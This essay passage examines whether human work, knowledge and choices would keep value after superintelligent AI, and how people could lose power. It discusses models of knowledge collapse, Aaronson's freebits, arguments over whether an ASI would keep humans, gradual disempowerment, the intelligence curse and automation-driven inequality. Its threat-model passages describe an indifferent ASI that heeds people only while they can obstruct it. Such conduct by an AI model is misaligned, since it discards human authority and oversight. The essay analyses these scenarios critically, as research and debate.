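That rate is only a rough guide to what their knowledge was worth. A doctor who can earn $150 an hour in a clinic will not grade an AI's answers for $20, so the pay partly reflects what experts could earn elsewhere. The developer might have gained much more than $85 from an hour's work. The figure is also from 2025, so it can't show how demand has changed as models have improved.

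The price of human knowledge could rise or fall. *Dream machine* predicts that the value of data with proof of a human author will rise sharply over five years, and interprets recent music licensing deals partly as attempts to secure such data. This forecast relies on model collapse being a serious problem in practice. But better models need fewer people to correct them. Suppose a developer replaces 10,000 contractors on $30 an hour with 500 leading specialists on $200. The average rate rises almost sevenfold, but total pay falls from $300,000 an hour to $100,000, and 9,500 fewer people are paid for what they know. A rising price for expertise would therefore be poor evidence that most people's knowledge was still in demand.

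### When people stop learning

People might also stop producing knowledge while others still need it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present an economic model in which a good decision takes both general and specific knowledge. For example, an investor needs general knowledge about shares and bonds, and specific knowledge about her own income, plans and tolerance for risk (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). Each kind is more useful with the other. People usually learn both together, and in doing so add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.

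An AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to learn. In an invented example, general knowledge starts at 10. Each year a tenth of it goes out of date, and people who learn replace what was lost. The value of a decision is general knowledge multiplied by how well the choice fits the person's situation. Someone who learns gets a perfect fit but spends effort worth 2, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8. Someone who follows an AI whose advice fits 70% as well makes no effort and gets 10 × 0.7 = 7, so people keep learning.

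If the AI improves to 90%, following it brings 9, and everyone stops learning.

| Years since people stopped | General knowledge | Value of following the AI | Value of learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.8 |

Within two years people are worse off than they were before the AI improved. But no individual gains by going back to learning, because one person adds almost nothing to the shared stock of knowledge. In the full model, too, general knowledge can eventually vanish if the AI's accuracy passes a threshold and people's effort responds strongly enough. People would be best off with an AI of intermediate accuracy.

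The example also shows why a limit on accuracy might come too late. After five years, an AI with 70% accuracy would still bring 4.1, while learning would bring 3.9. Without AI, people would have to learn again, and the stock would recover. The Stone Center therefore describes a two-stage policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A gentler remedy is to improve how we collect and share what people learn, which in the model always makes people better off and collapse less likely.

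Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations do not overlap and that everyone in them is identical. Real communities include older people who can teach the young what they have learned, and people who enjoy learning. If a fifth of the people in the example kept learning whatever the AI offered, general knowledge would settle at 2 instead of falling to zero, though everyone would still be much worse off.

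*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model, in which an AI combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people know. Several AIs that each specialise in one topic or community do better than a single AI for everything.

The collapse model's most important assumption for premise 1 is that general knowledge comes only from people. In 2026, machines were already adding to general knowledge in mathematics. If they could do the same in every field, knowledge would keep growing after people stopped learning. Otherwise, their advice would get worse as the knowledge behind it went out of date, and AI developers would have a reason to pay people to start learning again.

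Even in the first case, people would lose something. The economist Thiemo Fetzer argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that free answers weaken the incentive to retrace the reasoning behind them. A mathematician who had never retraced a proof would probably not notice that a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly allowed zero as a value.

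## What a superintelligence could learn only from people

A machine that became good enough at mathematics could discover theorems without people's help. But some information starts out in one person's head, such as where she left the spare key or whether she wants to get married. It is hardest to see how people would remain useful to a superintelligence that has read every record, can put sensors almost anywhere and understands each person better than their friends do.

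### Local facts

The best-known argument that no central mind could know enough comes from a dispute about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers must know which ships have room this week. Other people know about an idle machine, or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies.

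Hayek thought planners could not collect this knowledge because it would reach them as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. A planner's table might show 500 tonnes of free cargo space at a port, but not that 300 tonnes of it is on a ship that leaves tonight and smells of fish. A tea merchant would need to know both facts. So planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

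An ASI would not need the table of totals. Planners relied on it because no office could read a million separate reports in time, but an ASI could read them all, or put a camera and a chemical sensor in every ship's hold. Filming everyone's surroundings at one megabit per second would produce about 32 trillion gigabytes a year, an enormous amount to store, but the ASI could discard most of it immediately. Hayek's argument also favours local decision-makers over central ones, whether they are humans or machines, so it could support leaving decisions to a robot on the ship.

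Sensors can't record what happened before they were installed, however. Suppose an old woman is the last person who remembers which of a village's 40 fields a factory once used as a chemical dump. An ASI could find the field without her by testing the soil. If each test cost $500, checking one field at a time would take about 20 tests on average and cost about $10,000, whereas asking her would take one phone call. Some of what she remembers, such as a promise someone made to her in private, may have left no physical evidence to test.

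People have two advantages as sources of local facts. They witnessed events that nobody recorded, and asking them often takes fewer resources than investigating. The first advantage would shrink as sensors spread and older people died. The second would disappear if measuring took fewer resources than asking.

### What people want

The dispersed knowledge Hayek described also included people's goals, "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". In a market, prices carry some of this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Those with a good substitute switch first and those who badly need tin pay more, so their choices show how much they need it. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would have to work out how much each resource mattered relative to the others. For an ASI that served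 people, the answer would depend on what people wanted.

Many of people's wants exist before anyone asks about them, and leave evidence. A superintelligence that had watched someone eat for ten years could probably predict her dinner order. It would then learn very little from hearing the order, although this was once the kind of thing only she knew.

Other wants form only when someone chooses. A woman torn between a job in Lisbon and staying near her father may have no settled preference yet. She makes up her mind by imagining both lives, talking to her sister and perhaps visiting Lisbon on a rainy day. An ASI could try to predict her choice, but it would be forecasting an event, and it would need to know about details such as the rain. Its involvement could also change what she chooses. If it told her its prediction, she might take it as advice or do the opposite out of annoyance, and if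 she were determined to prove it wrong, no prediction it told her could be correct.

Whole societies also change what they want. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines an AI that writes 5,000 new songs in the style of "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude". Most people would say it had matched only the Beatles' technical skill. The Beatles also changed what listeners thought good music was, so people now judge songs by a standard the band helped create. A perfect model of what listeners liked in 1962 would not have been enough to predict what they would like in 1967. An ASI would also have had to predict the Beatles' decisions and the public's response to them.

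Aaronson accepts that an AI might one day change people's tastes in the same way, and asks whether people would want to let it. If it could change tastes reliably, it could also predict them more easily, so it would have less to learn from asking people.

### Whether a prediction can replace a choice

Suppose a hospital's ASI predicts whether patients would agree to an operation, and it is right about 98% of those it expects to agree. If surgeons operated on 10,000 of these patients without asking, 200 would have an operation they would have refused. If the ASI were right about 99.99% of them, only one would, and the patients' answers would be almost worthless as information.

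But the patients would still have reason to complain, including the 9,999 whom the ASI got right, because nobody had asked them. Consent gives a surgeon permission as well as information. Similarly, if everyone at a wedding is certain that the bride will say yes, her answer gives them almost no information, but the couple are not married until she gives it. Voters also still have to vote for a candidate to be elected, even if an opinion poll has predicted the result perfectly.

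Doctors sometimes act on a predicted choice because they can't ask the patient. For example, if she is unconscious, her family may explain what she would have wanted. If she wakes up and disagrees, her answer overrides the prediction.

So a prediction can replace someone's choice as evidence of what she wants, but it can't replace a decision that she has the right to make. This does not refute premise 3, which concerns only information. But the argument for worthlessness leaves out people's ability to give permission, which is neither work nor knowledge. Their permission would matter to an ASI only if it respected people's authority over their own lives or obeyed laws that protected that authority.

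### Limits to predicting a brain

An ASI might be unable to predict some choices at all. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially, so a forecast eventually becomes useless even if it starts from very good measurements. *AI Needs Us?* gives the example of balls on a billiard table. To predict the ninth collision, a forecaster has to account for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and to predict the 56th, they have to account for every elementary particle in the universe.

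Better instruments extend a forecast only a little. If the error doubles every second, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely keeps the forecast accurate for only ten more seconds. Keeping it accurate for an extra minute would take about a billion billion times the precision.

Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole turns atomic-scale differences into different decisions, or how quickly. Even a chaotic brain would be predictable in many ways. Meteorologists can't tell whether it will rain in Madrid on a particular day next July, but they know July will be hotter than January. Similarly, chaos might affect which word a man says first but not whether he would sell his house for a dollar.

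An ASI could also achieve its goals without long forecasts. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers and doesn't need to calculate where it will be after twenty bounces. Likewise, an ASI that could keep watching a person and adjusting its plans might rarely need to know what that person would do next month.

### Aaronson's argument from physics

A perfect measurement of a deterministic system would in principle allow a perfect forecast, even if the system were chaotic. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether the laws of physics rule out such a measurement of a living brain.

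Aaronson rejects the popular idea that quantum randomness is enough to make people free. No one can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physics gives the exact probabilities, and almost exactly the expected fraction of a large sample will have decayed by any given time. He imagines a robot that uses decaying atoms as its source of random numbers. If an engineer replaced the atoms with a program that imitated them, it would be odd to say that the robot had lost its free will.

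He is looking for a stronger kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can reliably assign even the probabilities. His argument relies on the no-cloning theorem, which states that no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. The simplest case is a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in the state

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

When someone measures it, the result is 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β² (taking α and β to be ordinary real numbers). Now suppose a machine can copy a definite 0 and a definite 1. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to those two states fixes what it does to any combination of them:

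machine's output = α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

two true copies = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measurements of two true copies would disagree half the time. The machine's two qubits always agree, so it has not made a copy. It also can't make one by measuring the original to find α and β, because the measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

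Aaronson then describes how this could make a person unpredictable:

1. The universe began in some quantum state, and no known law gives even the probabilities of the possible states.
2. Some qubits may have survived from that time without any larger object on their path recording what they were. Aaronson calls these freebits.
3. A freebit reaches someone's brain, perhaps as a photon, and moves a few molecules near one of the channels that control whether a neuron fires.
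4. Chaos in the brain magnifies the difference until the person makes a different decision.

A machine could not copy the freebit, or measure it without disturbing it. So even a machine that knew everything else about the person could not give reliable odds on the decision.

The second step is the most doubtful. If the photon came from a laser in the next room, a predictor could work out the odds by measuring the laser. A freebit must therefore have travelled from the early universe without passing through anything like a laser. The cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, meets most of the requirements. But a predictor might have been able to measure the hot matter that emitted it, as it could the laser. The radiation also wouldn't reach a miner deep underground. Aaronson doubts that going underground would take away the miner's freedom, so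 he concludes that this radiation can't be the whole explanation.

The fourth step depends on facts about the brain. If the magnification took days, an ASI could still forecast what someone would do in the next hour. If the photon also left traces outside the brain, the ASI could measure those. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, said nobody yet knew how much of the randomness in neurons came from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat.

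Aaronson remains sceptical of the freebit picture and claims only that it is coherent and that experiments could refute it. In the 2024 talk he describes the alternative, a brain with a "clean digital abstraction layer" of neurons that either fire or don't, where the quantum details are irrelevant noise. The no-cloning theorem would not stop machines from copying such a brain, because it doesn't apply to ordinary information.

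### Replacing a person with a random number generator

Suppose Aaronson's picture is right, and no ASI can ever predict people completely. We can find out what their unpredictability is worth by imagining them replaced with a hardware random number generator.

If the generator costs $50 and produces a million random bits a second for five years, it yields about 3 trillion bits per dollar. A person who tosses a coin once a second for $15 an hour produces 240 bits per dollar, so each of their bits costs about 13 billion times as much. Premise 4, that cheaper sources exist elsewhere, is therefore clearly true for pure noise.

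The generator could also be in a restaurant with ten dishes on the menu, where the ASI that runs the kitchen has no idea which one a new guest would like best.

| Who chooses the dish | Surprisal | Chance that it is the guest's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The guest | 3.3 bits | 100% |
| The generator | 3.3 bits | 10% |

The two messages are equally unpredictable, but only the guest's depends on what the guest wants, so random bits can't replace it. Unpredictability alone is worth almost nothing, because anyone can generate as many random bits as they like at almost no cost. To be valuable, a message must also bear on something the receiver cares about, as in the example of the coin flips and the sealed boxes.

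Freebits would not raise the price. People who need random numbers, to encrypt a message for example, want numbers with known probabilities. A generator can supply these, but freebits cannot because their uncertainty is Knightian, which means their probabilities are unknown. Aaronson thinks freebits could do more in a brain than add noise, since they would be part of how a particular person reaches a decision. But freebits would not give the ASI a reason to care about that decision.

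### Scarce choices

Aaronson's 2024 talk offers a different reason why human choices might matter: an AI that can always produce another version of a work never commits to any of them. Aaronson had used AI to write poems and make pictures, but however good they were, he never wanted to frame one, because he knew he could refresh the page and get a thousand others that were just as good.

People don't live long enough to make every possible work, and they can't rewind their lives and try again. A novelist who publishes a book has given up the other books she could have written in those years. Aaronson therefore expects frailty and mortality to remain the main things that make people special after machines overtake their abilities. That fits Imas's finding that being the only copy added more to the price of a human-made print than to that of an AI-made one.

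Aaronson admits that the comparison is unfair to AI, which would seem just as committed if everybody agreed not to look at its other versions. A developer could run a model once, publish a single poem and delete the model, which would make the poem as unrepeatable as anything a person had written.

Scarcity isn't enough to make something valuable either. Every handwritten shopping list is unique, and most are thrown away. Like unpredictability, scarcity seems to increase the value of choices that somebody already cares about. But the argument from scarcity doesn't depend on freebits, because the novelist would still have only one life in which to write her book even if an ASI could predict which book she would write.

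### People as an object of study

People might also be valuable to a superintelligence as something to study, even if they had nothing to teach it. Elon Musk has argued for years that this could keep them safe. In 2023 he announced an AI called TruthGPT and said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy people "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity*). That July, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023).

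He gave a fuller version in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that Mars is boring compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks, and that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see what happens to humanity. He argued that destroying people would free enough material for only slightly more robots, and would lose all the information associated with humanity. Patel objected that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little, and Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds.

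Musk is right that an ASI able to build solar collectors throughout the solar system would lose very little by leaving Earth to people, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. But this protects people only if the ASI would rather keep them than use the planet for something else. If it just wants Earth to be as interesting as possible, Patel's objection still applies.

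Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general objection on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an ASI that loves symmetry. It could get some symmetry by keeping people, who are roughly symmetrical and make plenty of symmetrical car wheels, but it could get more by rearranging their atoms into something more symmetrical or building factories that made better wheels. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and keep the clones in crowded farms that use few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same applies to an ASI that loves truth, because people are not the most efficient way to produce truths either.

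Their real-life comparison is the egg industry. Hens are people's cheapest source of eggs, which has kept them in existence but hasn't given them good lives. Farmers crammed them together and bred them to lay faster. Pressure to treat them better came from people who cared about the hens as well as the eggs.

The website gives similar replies to other reasons for keeping people. If an ASI benefited from a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed more from one another than people do and used less energy (*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*). If it valued history, it could store a record of humanity instead of keeping people (*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*). It might not feel fascination either. Investigating new things is useful for almost any goal, but *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a machine could do it without feeling anything like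 human curiosity.

These replies work well against goals that people happen to serve, such as making wheels or supplying variety, but less well against goals that refer to people themselves. An ASI whose goal was to learn what humanity would do over the next thousand years could not find out by studying a different species of its own design. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an ASI is very unlikely to end up with exactly that goal, and that the result could be horrible if it did. Biologists learn a great deal about mice by keeping them in cages, and an ASI might similarly learn more from a thousand towns whose conditions it controlled than from one free civilisation.

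A reader of *AI Needs Us?* suggested that even an ASI that didn't find people fascinating might study them to predict how other civilisations, or the AIs they had built, would behave if it expected to meet them. Humanity is the only known species that builds AIs. But the same reader expected the ASI to switch to simulations once it had checked them against enough real people. The essay replies that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might be conscious, a problem it takes from the novelist Iain M. Banks. If so, the ASI would still be studying people, though not those alive today.

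Musk's own comparisons have become less reassuring. In an interview published in December 2026, he compared humanity's future to that of small groups of chimpanzees, which an ASI might watch as researchers watch primates in the wild (Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he also guessed that aliens had never made contact because they were like travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees and leave after one look because there is nothing to discuss. If advanced aliens would lose interest that quickly, an ASI might too.

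In the same interview, Musk also argued for keeping people as civilisation's backup, because they have shown that they can survive on Earth, while digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable. An ASI worried about its own failure might agree for a time. But it could also build its own backups, and it would want human ones only if people would restore something it valued.

### What an indifferent ASI would want to know

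An ASI's goals determine whether information that only people hold is worth anything to it, but not whether people hold such information. The old woman remembers the chemical dump whatever the ASI wants, and its goals don't affect whether freebits exist. In the table, the ASI is indifferent to people's welfare and has some other goal, such as building as many computers as possible.

| What people could provide | Could the ASI manage without them? | Would it still want this? |
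|---|---|---|
| Local facts | Usually, though asking may be cheaper | Yes, if the facts affect its plans |
| Their preferences | Often, by predicting them | Only while people can help or obstruct it |
| Unpredictable choices | Perhaps never, if freebits exist | Not for their unpredictability |
| Themselves as an object of study | Partly, from records and simulations | Only if human behaviour helps it to predict something else it cares about |

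The value of local facts depends least on the ASI's goals. Even an ASI whose goals concerned only computers would benefit from knowing about a chemical dump under the site of its next data centre. But local facts would also be the easiest for sensors to collect.

A superintelligence that cared about people would have a lasting reason to ask them what they wanted, since their answers would help define success. But an indifferent superintelligence would not start caring about people just because they have preferences.

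Aaronson accepts that even if his argument is right and physics makes every person unique and impossible to copy, this wouldn't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about that uniqueness. He suggests, only half seriously, giving AIs a religion whose first commandment would be to value minds that can't be copied or backed up, and to defer to their wishes because such minds get only one chance. He isn't sure this would help. Developers would still have to make the AI believe in the religion, and if they could do that, they could presumably teach it to care about people directly.

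An ASI that was indifferent to people might still take their wishes seriously while it depended on their cooperation. If it needed a town's permission to build a power station, it would want to know what the residents would accept, and might pay them generously to agree. It would have no use for their opinion once they could no longer stop the project.

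## What happens to people's power when their work is not needed

People whose work is no longer needed can lose the power to obstruct other people, as well as the power to obstruct machines. When train drivers strike, passengers can't get to work, and the railway loses money until the two sides agree. If the trains drove themselves, the railway could ignore a strike indefinitely. The former drivers might live comfortably on a pension but would have little leverage if the railway decided to cut it.

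Economic worthlessness would matter even in a world rich enough to support everyone. Employers and governments treat people well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and obey orders. People whom nobody needed would have to rely on their votes, their property or other people's goodwill for good treatment.

### Economy, state and culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies in this way without any AI rebelling or any group seizing power. They think that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not function without them. If AI removes that need, the loss of influence could spread from one to the next:

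1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't lose business to those that do. As wages shrink, most people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
2. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits. Educating citizens no longer brings in much revenue. AI also takes over from soldiers, police and officials, who could once have refused an order.
3. AI supplies more of people's news, entertainment, advice and even friendship. Companies also use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law.
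4. The new opinions and laws make it easier to replace more workers.

People could lose power this way without anyone intending it. A manager who replaces a clerk and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot may both be making sensible choices, and each AI may be doing exactly what its user asked.

The least familiar argument is about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which has limited the damage they do. A sect that forbade eating would soon run out of members. If AIs could keep an ideology going by themselves, it could do more harm to people without dying out.

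Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

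Retired people don't work, yet they keep political power because they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. But they live in states that still need other people to work, collect taxes and serve in the army, and many of those people have parents on a pension. No state has yet existed that needs none of its citizens, so no one knows how long voting rights would last in one.

Voters might also act before disempowerment had gone very far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If millions of people lost their jobs while they still had votes and their governments still needed soldiers and officials, they might well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would make this difficult, since a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. They describe plausible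 incentives but can't say how strong each would be.

### The comparison with oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the future to these rentier states, named for the rents they collect from a resource, usually oil. A government that taxes wages gains revenue from good schools, roads and courts because they help its citizens earn more, whereas one that sells oil only has to get the oil to a port. Many resource-rich countries have grown slowly and stayed poor, a pattern known as the resource curse.

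Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be worse than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work. Even a dictator with an oilfield needs human guards and officials. AI would not run out, and it could do the guards' work too.

This also affects the hope that people will find work in jobs where customers want a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine think governments would no longer have a reason to fund the schools.

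However, the share of a government's revenue that comes from resources does not determine how it treats its people. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Norway is one of the world's richest and happiest countries, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway already had a stable democracy and an efficient, fairly honest civil service when it found oil.

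Dictatorships with similar resource income can also differ in how many of their children survive. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

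*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024), the source of the comparison, argues that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they fear that opponents will overthrow them. Oman faced such a threat in the 1960s and 1970s. Its case is evidence against the simplest version of the intelligence curse, because Omanis got hospitals even though they contributed little to the treasury. But it supports the broader worry about bargaining power, since their ruler had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to remove that fear.

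Researchers disagree about how often oil harms democracy, which is the political form of the resource curse. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds that most published studies are consistent with a resource curse but differ on what causes it. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that had none. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already very democratic did not.

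Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any political curse from oil is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some new democracies to last. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while they were major oil producers. Guyana made an enormous oil discovery much more recently, and Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics had not changed as the theory predicts.

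These exceptions make it hard to claim that governments inevitably neglect people whose taxes they don't need. They also suggest that having strong democratic institutions before AGI arrives would help. But every oil state so far has needed people to staff its offices and army, so none shows what a government would do if it didn't need people for that work either.

### Who would own the machines

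People who couldn't earn a living might live on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that if machines fully replaced labour, ownership, and so income, would become more and more unequal.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. They think he was wrong about the past. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so as rich people accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less, and the carpenters who could use them earned more. Robots that needed no carpenter would remove this check on inequality.

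Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American incomes before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Incomes in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American ownership of public stocks | Over 0.9 |
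| Incomes after full automation, as an illustration | 0.95 |

If all income came from capital, incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect them to become even more unequal, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Homes don't help anyone build robots, so stocks would gain more from automation. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the stocks held by households, while the poorest half own 1%.

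The figure of 0.95 assumes that everyone then saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same return. In practice, people who saved more would keep pulling ahead. The rich can also invest in private companies that are closed to small investors, and these companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their workers more productive.

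Trammell and Patel's remedy is a global tax on capital, at higher rates for larger fortunes, with especially high taxes on large inheritances.

### A smaller share of a richer world

Someone could get richer and still lose influence. Suppose a woman on an island has no wage but owns $1 million in bonds, which pay her $50,000 a year. She spends half of this on machine-made goods and half on rent. The island's total income is $50 million, so she receives 0.1% of it. Total income then grows tenfold, to $500 million, and machine-made goods fall to a fifth of their old price.

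| | Before | After, if rents stay the same | After, if rents triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her income | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of everything she used to buy | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Her share of the island's income | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If rents stay the same, she can buy everything she bought before and have $20,000 left over. But her share of the island's income has fallen by 90%. If everyone on the island gives 1% of their income to political campaigns, her $500 has gone from one dollar in every thousand the campaigns receive to one in every ten thousand.

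Her lost influence could eventually make her poorer too. The island's government might let data centres take over land that people needed for housing, causing rents to triple, and she would have less say in that decision than before. She would still have an equal vote, so how much say she kept would depend largely on whether votes still counted.

Stocks might have served her better than bonds. But to keep her share of the island's income, her investments would have to grow as fast as the economy, and she would probably have to reinvest much of the money she lives on.

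### Albrecht's reply

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. Unless machines replace people perfectly, the share approaches zero only if capital grows faster than the workforce forever. But investors will keep adding machines only while the returns cover the machines' loss of value and reward them for waiting.

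Suppose AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, because better hardware keeps coming out, and savers want a return of 3%. Each new machine must then bring in at least 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. If returns ever fell below that, capital would stop growing, and labour might keep 20% or 30% of income. (Albrecht also writes that perfect replacement would make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model it doesn't, because the wage stays at the value of the compute a worker saves.)

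This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will fall to zero, but a weaker reason to expect equality. If 80% of income went to capital, and a few people owned most of the capital, everyone else would have to share what was left.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is more serious. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If governments took half of all capital income, investments would have to earn 10% before tax. People would build fewer machines until machines were scarce enough to earn that much. Workers would have less equipment and their wages would fall. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

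Whether the tax leaves people better off depends on how much of their income still comes from work. While wages are most people's main income, they could easily lose more in wages than they gained from the tax. But if wages had fallen to 2% of total income, halving them would cost workers only 1% of total income, and a tax that gave them 10% would more than make up for it. So the same tax could be a mistake early in automation and a good idea later, though Trammell and Patel accept that it would slow growth.

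### Property depends on power

Jan Kulveit makes a more basic objection in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, that economists assume property rights will survive without asking what keeps them in place. Owning something often just means that a state or company database lists you as the owner. That record is valuable because the state will enforce it, and despotic and colonial governments have often refused to. After AGI, shareholders would depend on courts and police, perhaps automated ones, to protect their income even though they contributed nothing and couldn't fight back.

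Kulveit also warns that each untested assumption makes a forecast less likely to be right. If a forecast depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. That calculation treats them as independent, which is probably too pessimistic, since a stable democracy would make several of them more likely at once. But it is hard to dispute his main point that property can't fully replace the bargaining power people get from work if they need bargaining power to keep their property.

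Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if people's work is not needed. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. People could deliberately preserve power that used to come with work, just as office workers go to the gym for the exercise they no longer get from their jobs. Trammell and Patel don't explain how to give everyone enough destructive power to be heard but too little to cause a catastrophe.

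A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights could survive, as one possibility among many. An AI might follow its developer's instructions as intended, and those need not include redistributing everyone's wealth. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses another idea, letting AIs own property themselves. An AI that relied on the courts to protect its savings might want them to protect everyone's. But it might be satisfied with courts that protected only AIs, as European settlers enforced property rights among themselves while taking other people's land.

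### Knowledge that people cannot check

People also need to understand a decision to influence it. Suppose a parliament votes on a 2,000-page tax law that an AI drafted, and the members have only another AI's summary to go by. They still have the legal power to reject the law, but they can't tell whether they should. Kulveit compares people in this position to five-year-olds, whose parents can usually change what the children want just by explaining the world to them.

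People could check more of what AI told them if they kept their own skills. Several studies suggest that using AI can weaken those skills or stop people from learning them.

The best evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The patients or the workload might have changed between the two periods, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop.

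Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without an AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

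Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it do the work.

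Only the colonoscopy study is about losing a skill, since the students and programmers were learning something new. None of the three studies followed people for years. The two experiments suggest that much of the harm is avoidable because it depends on how people use AI. But an employer who wants the work done quickly has little reason to insist that staff learn from it, especially one who expects to replace them.

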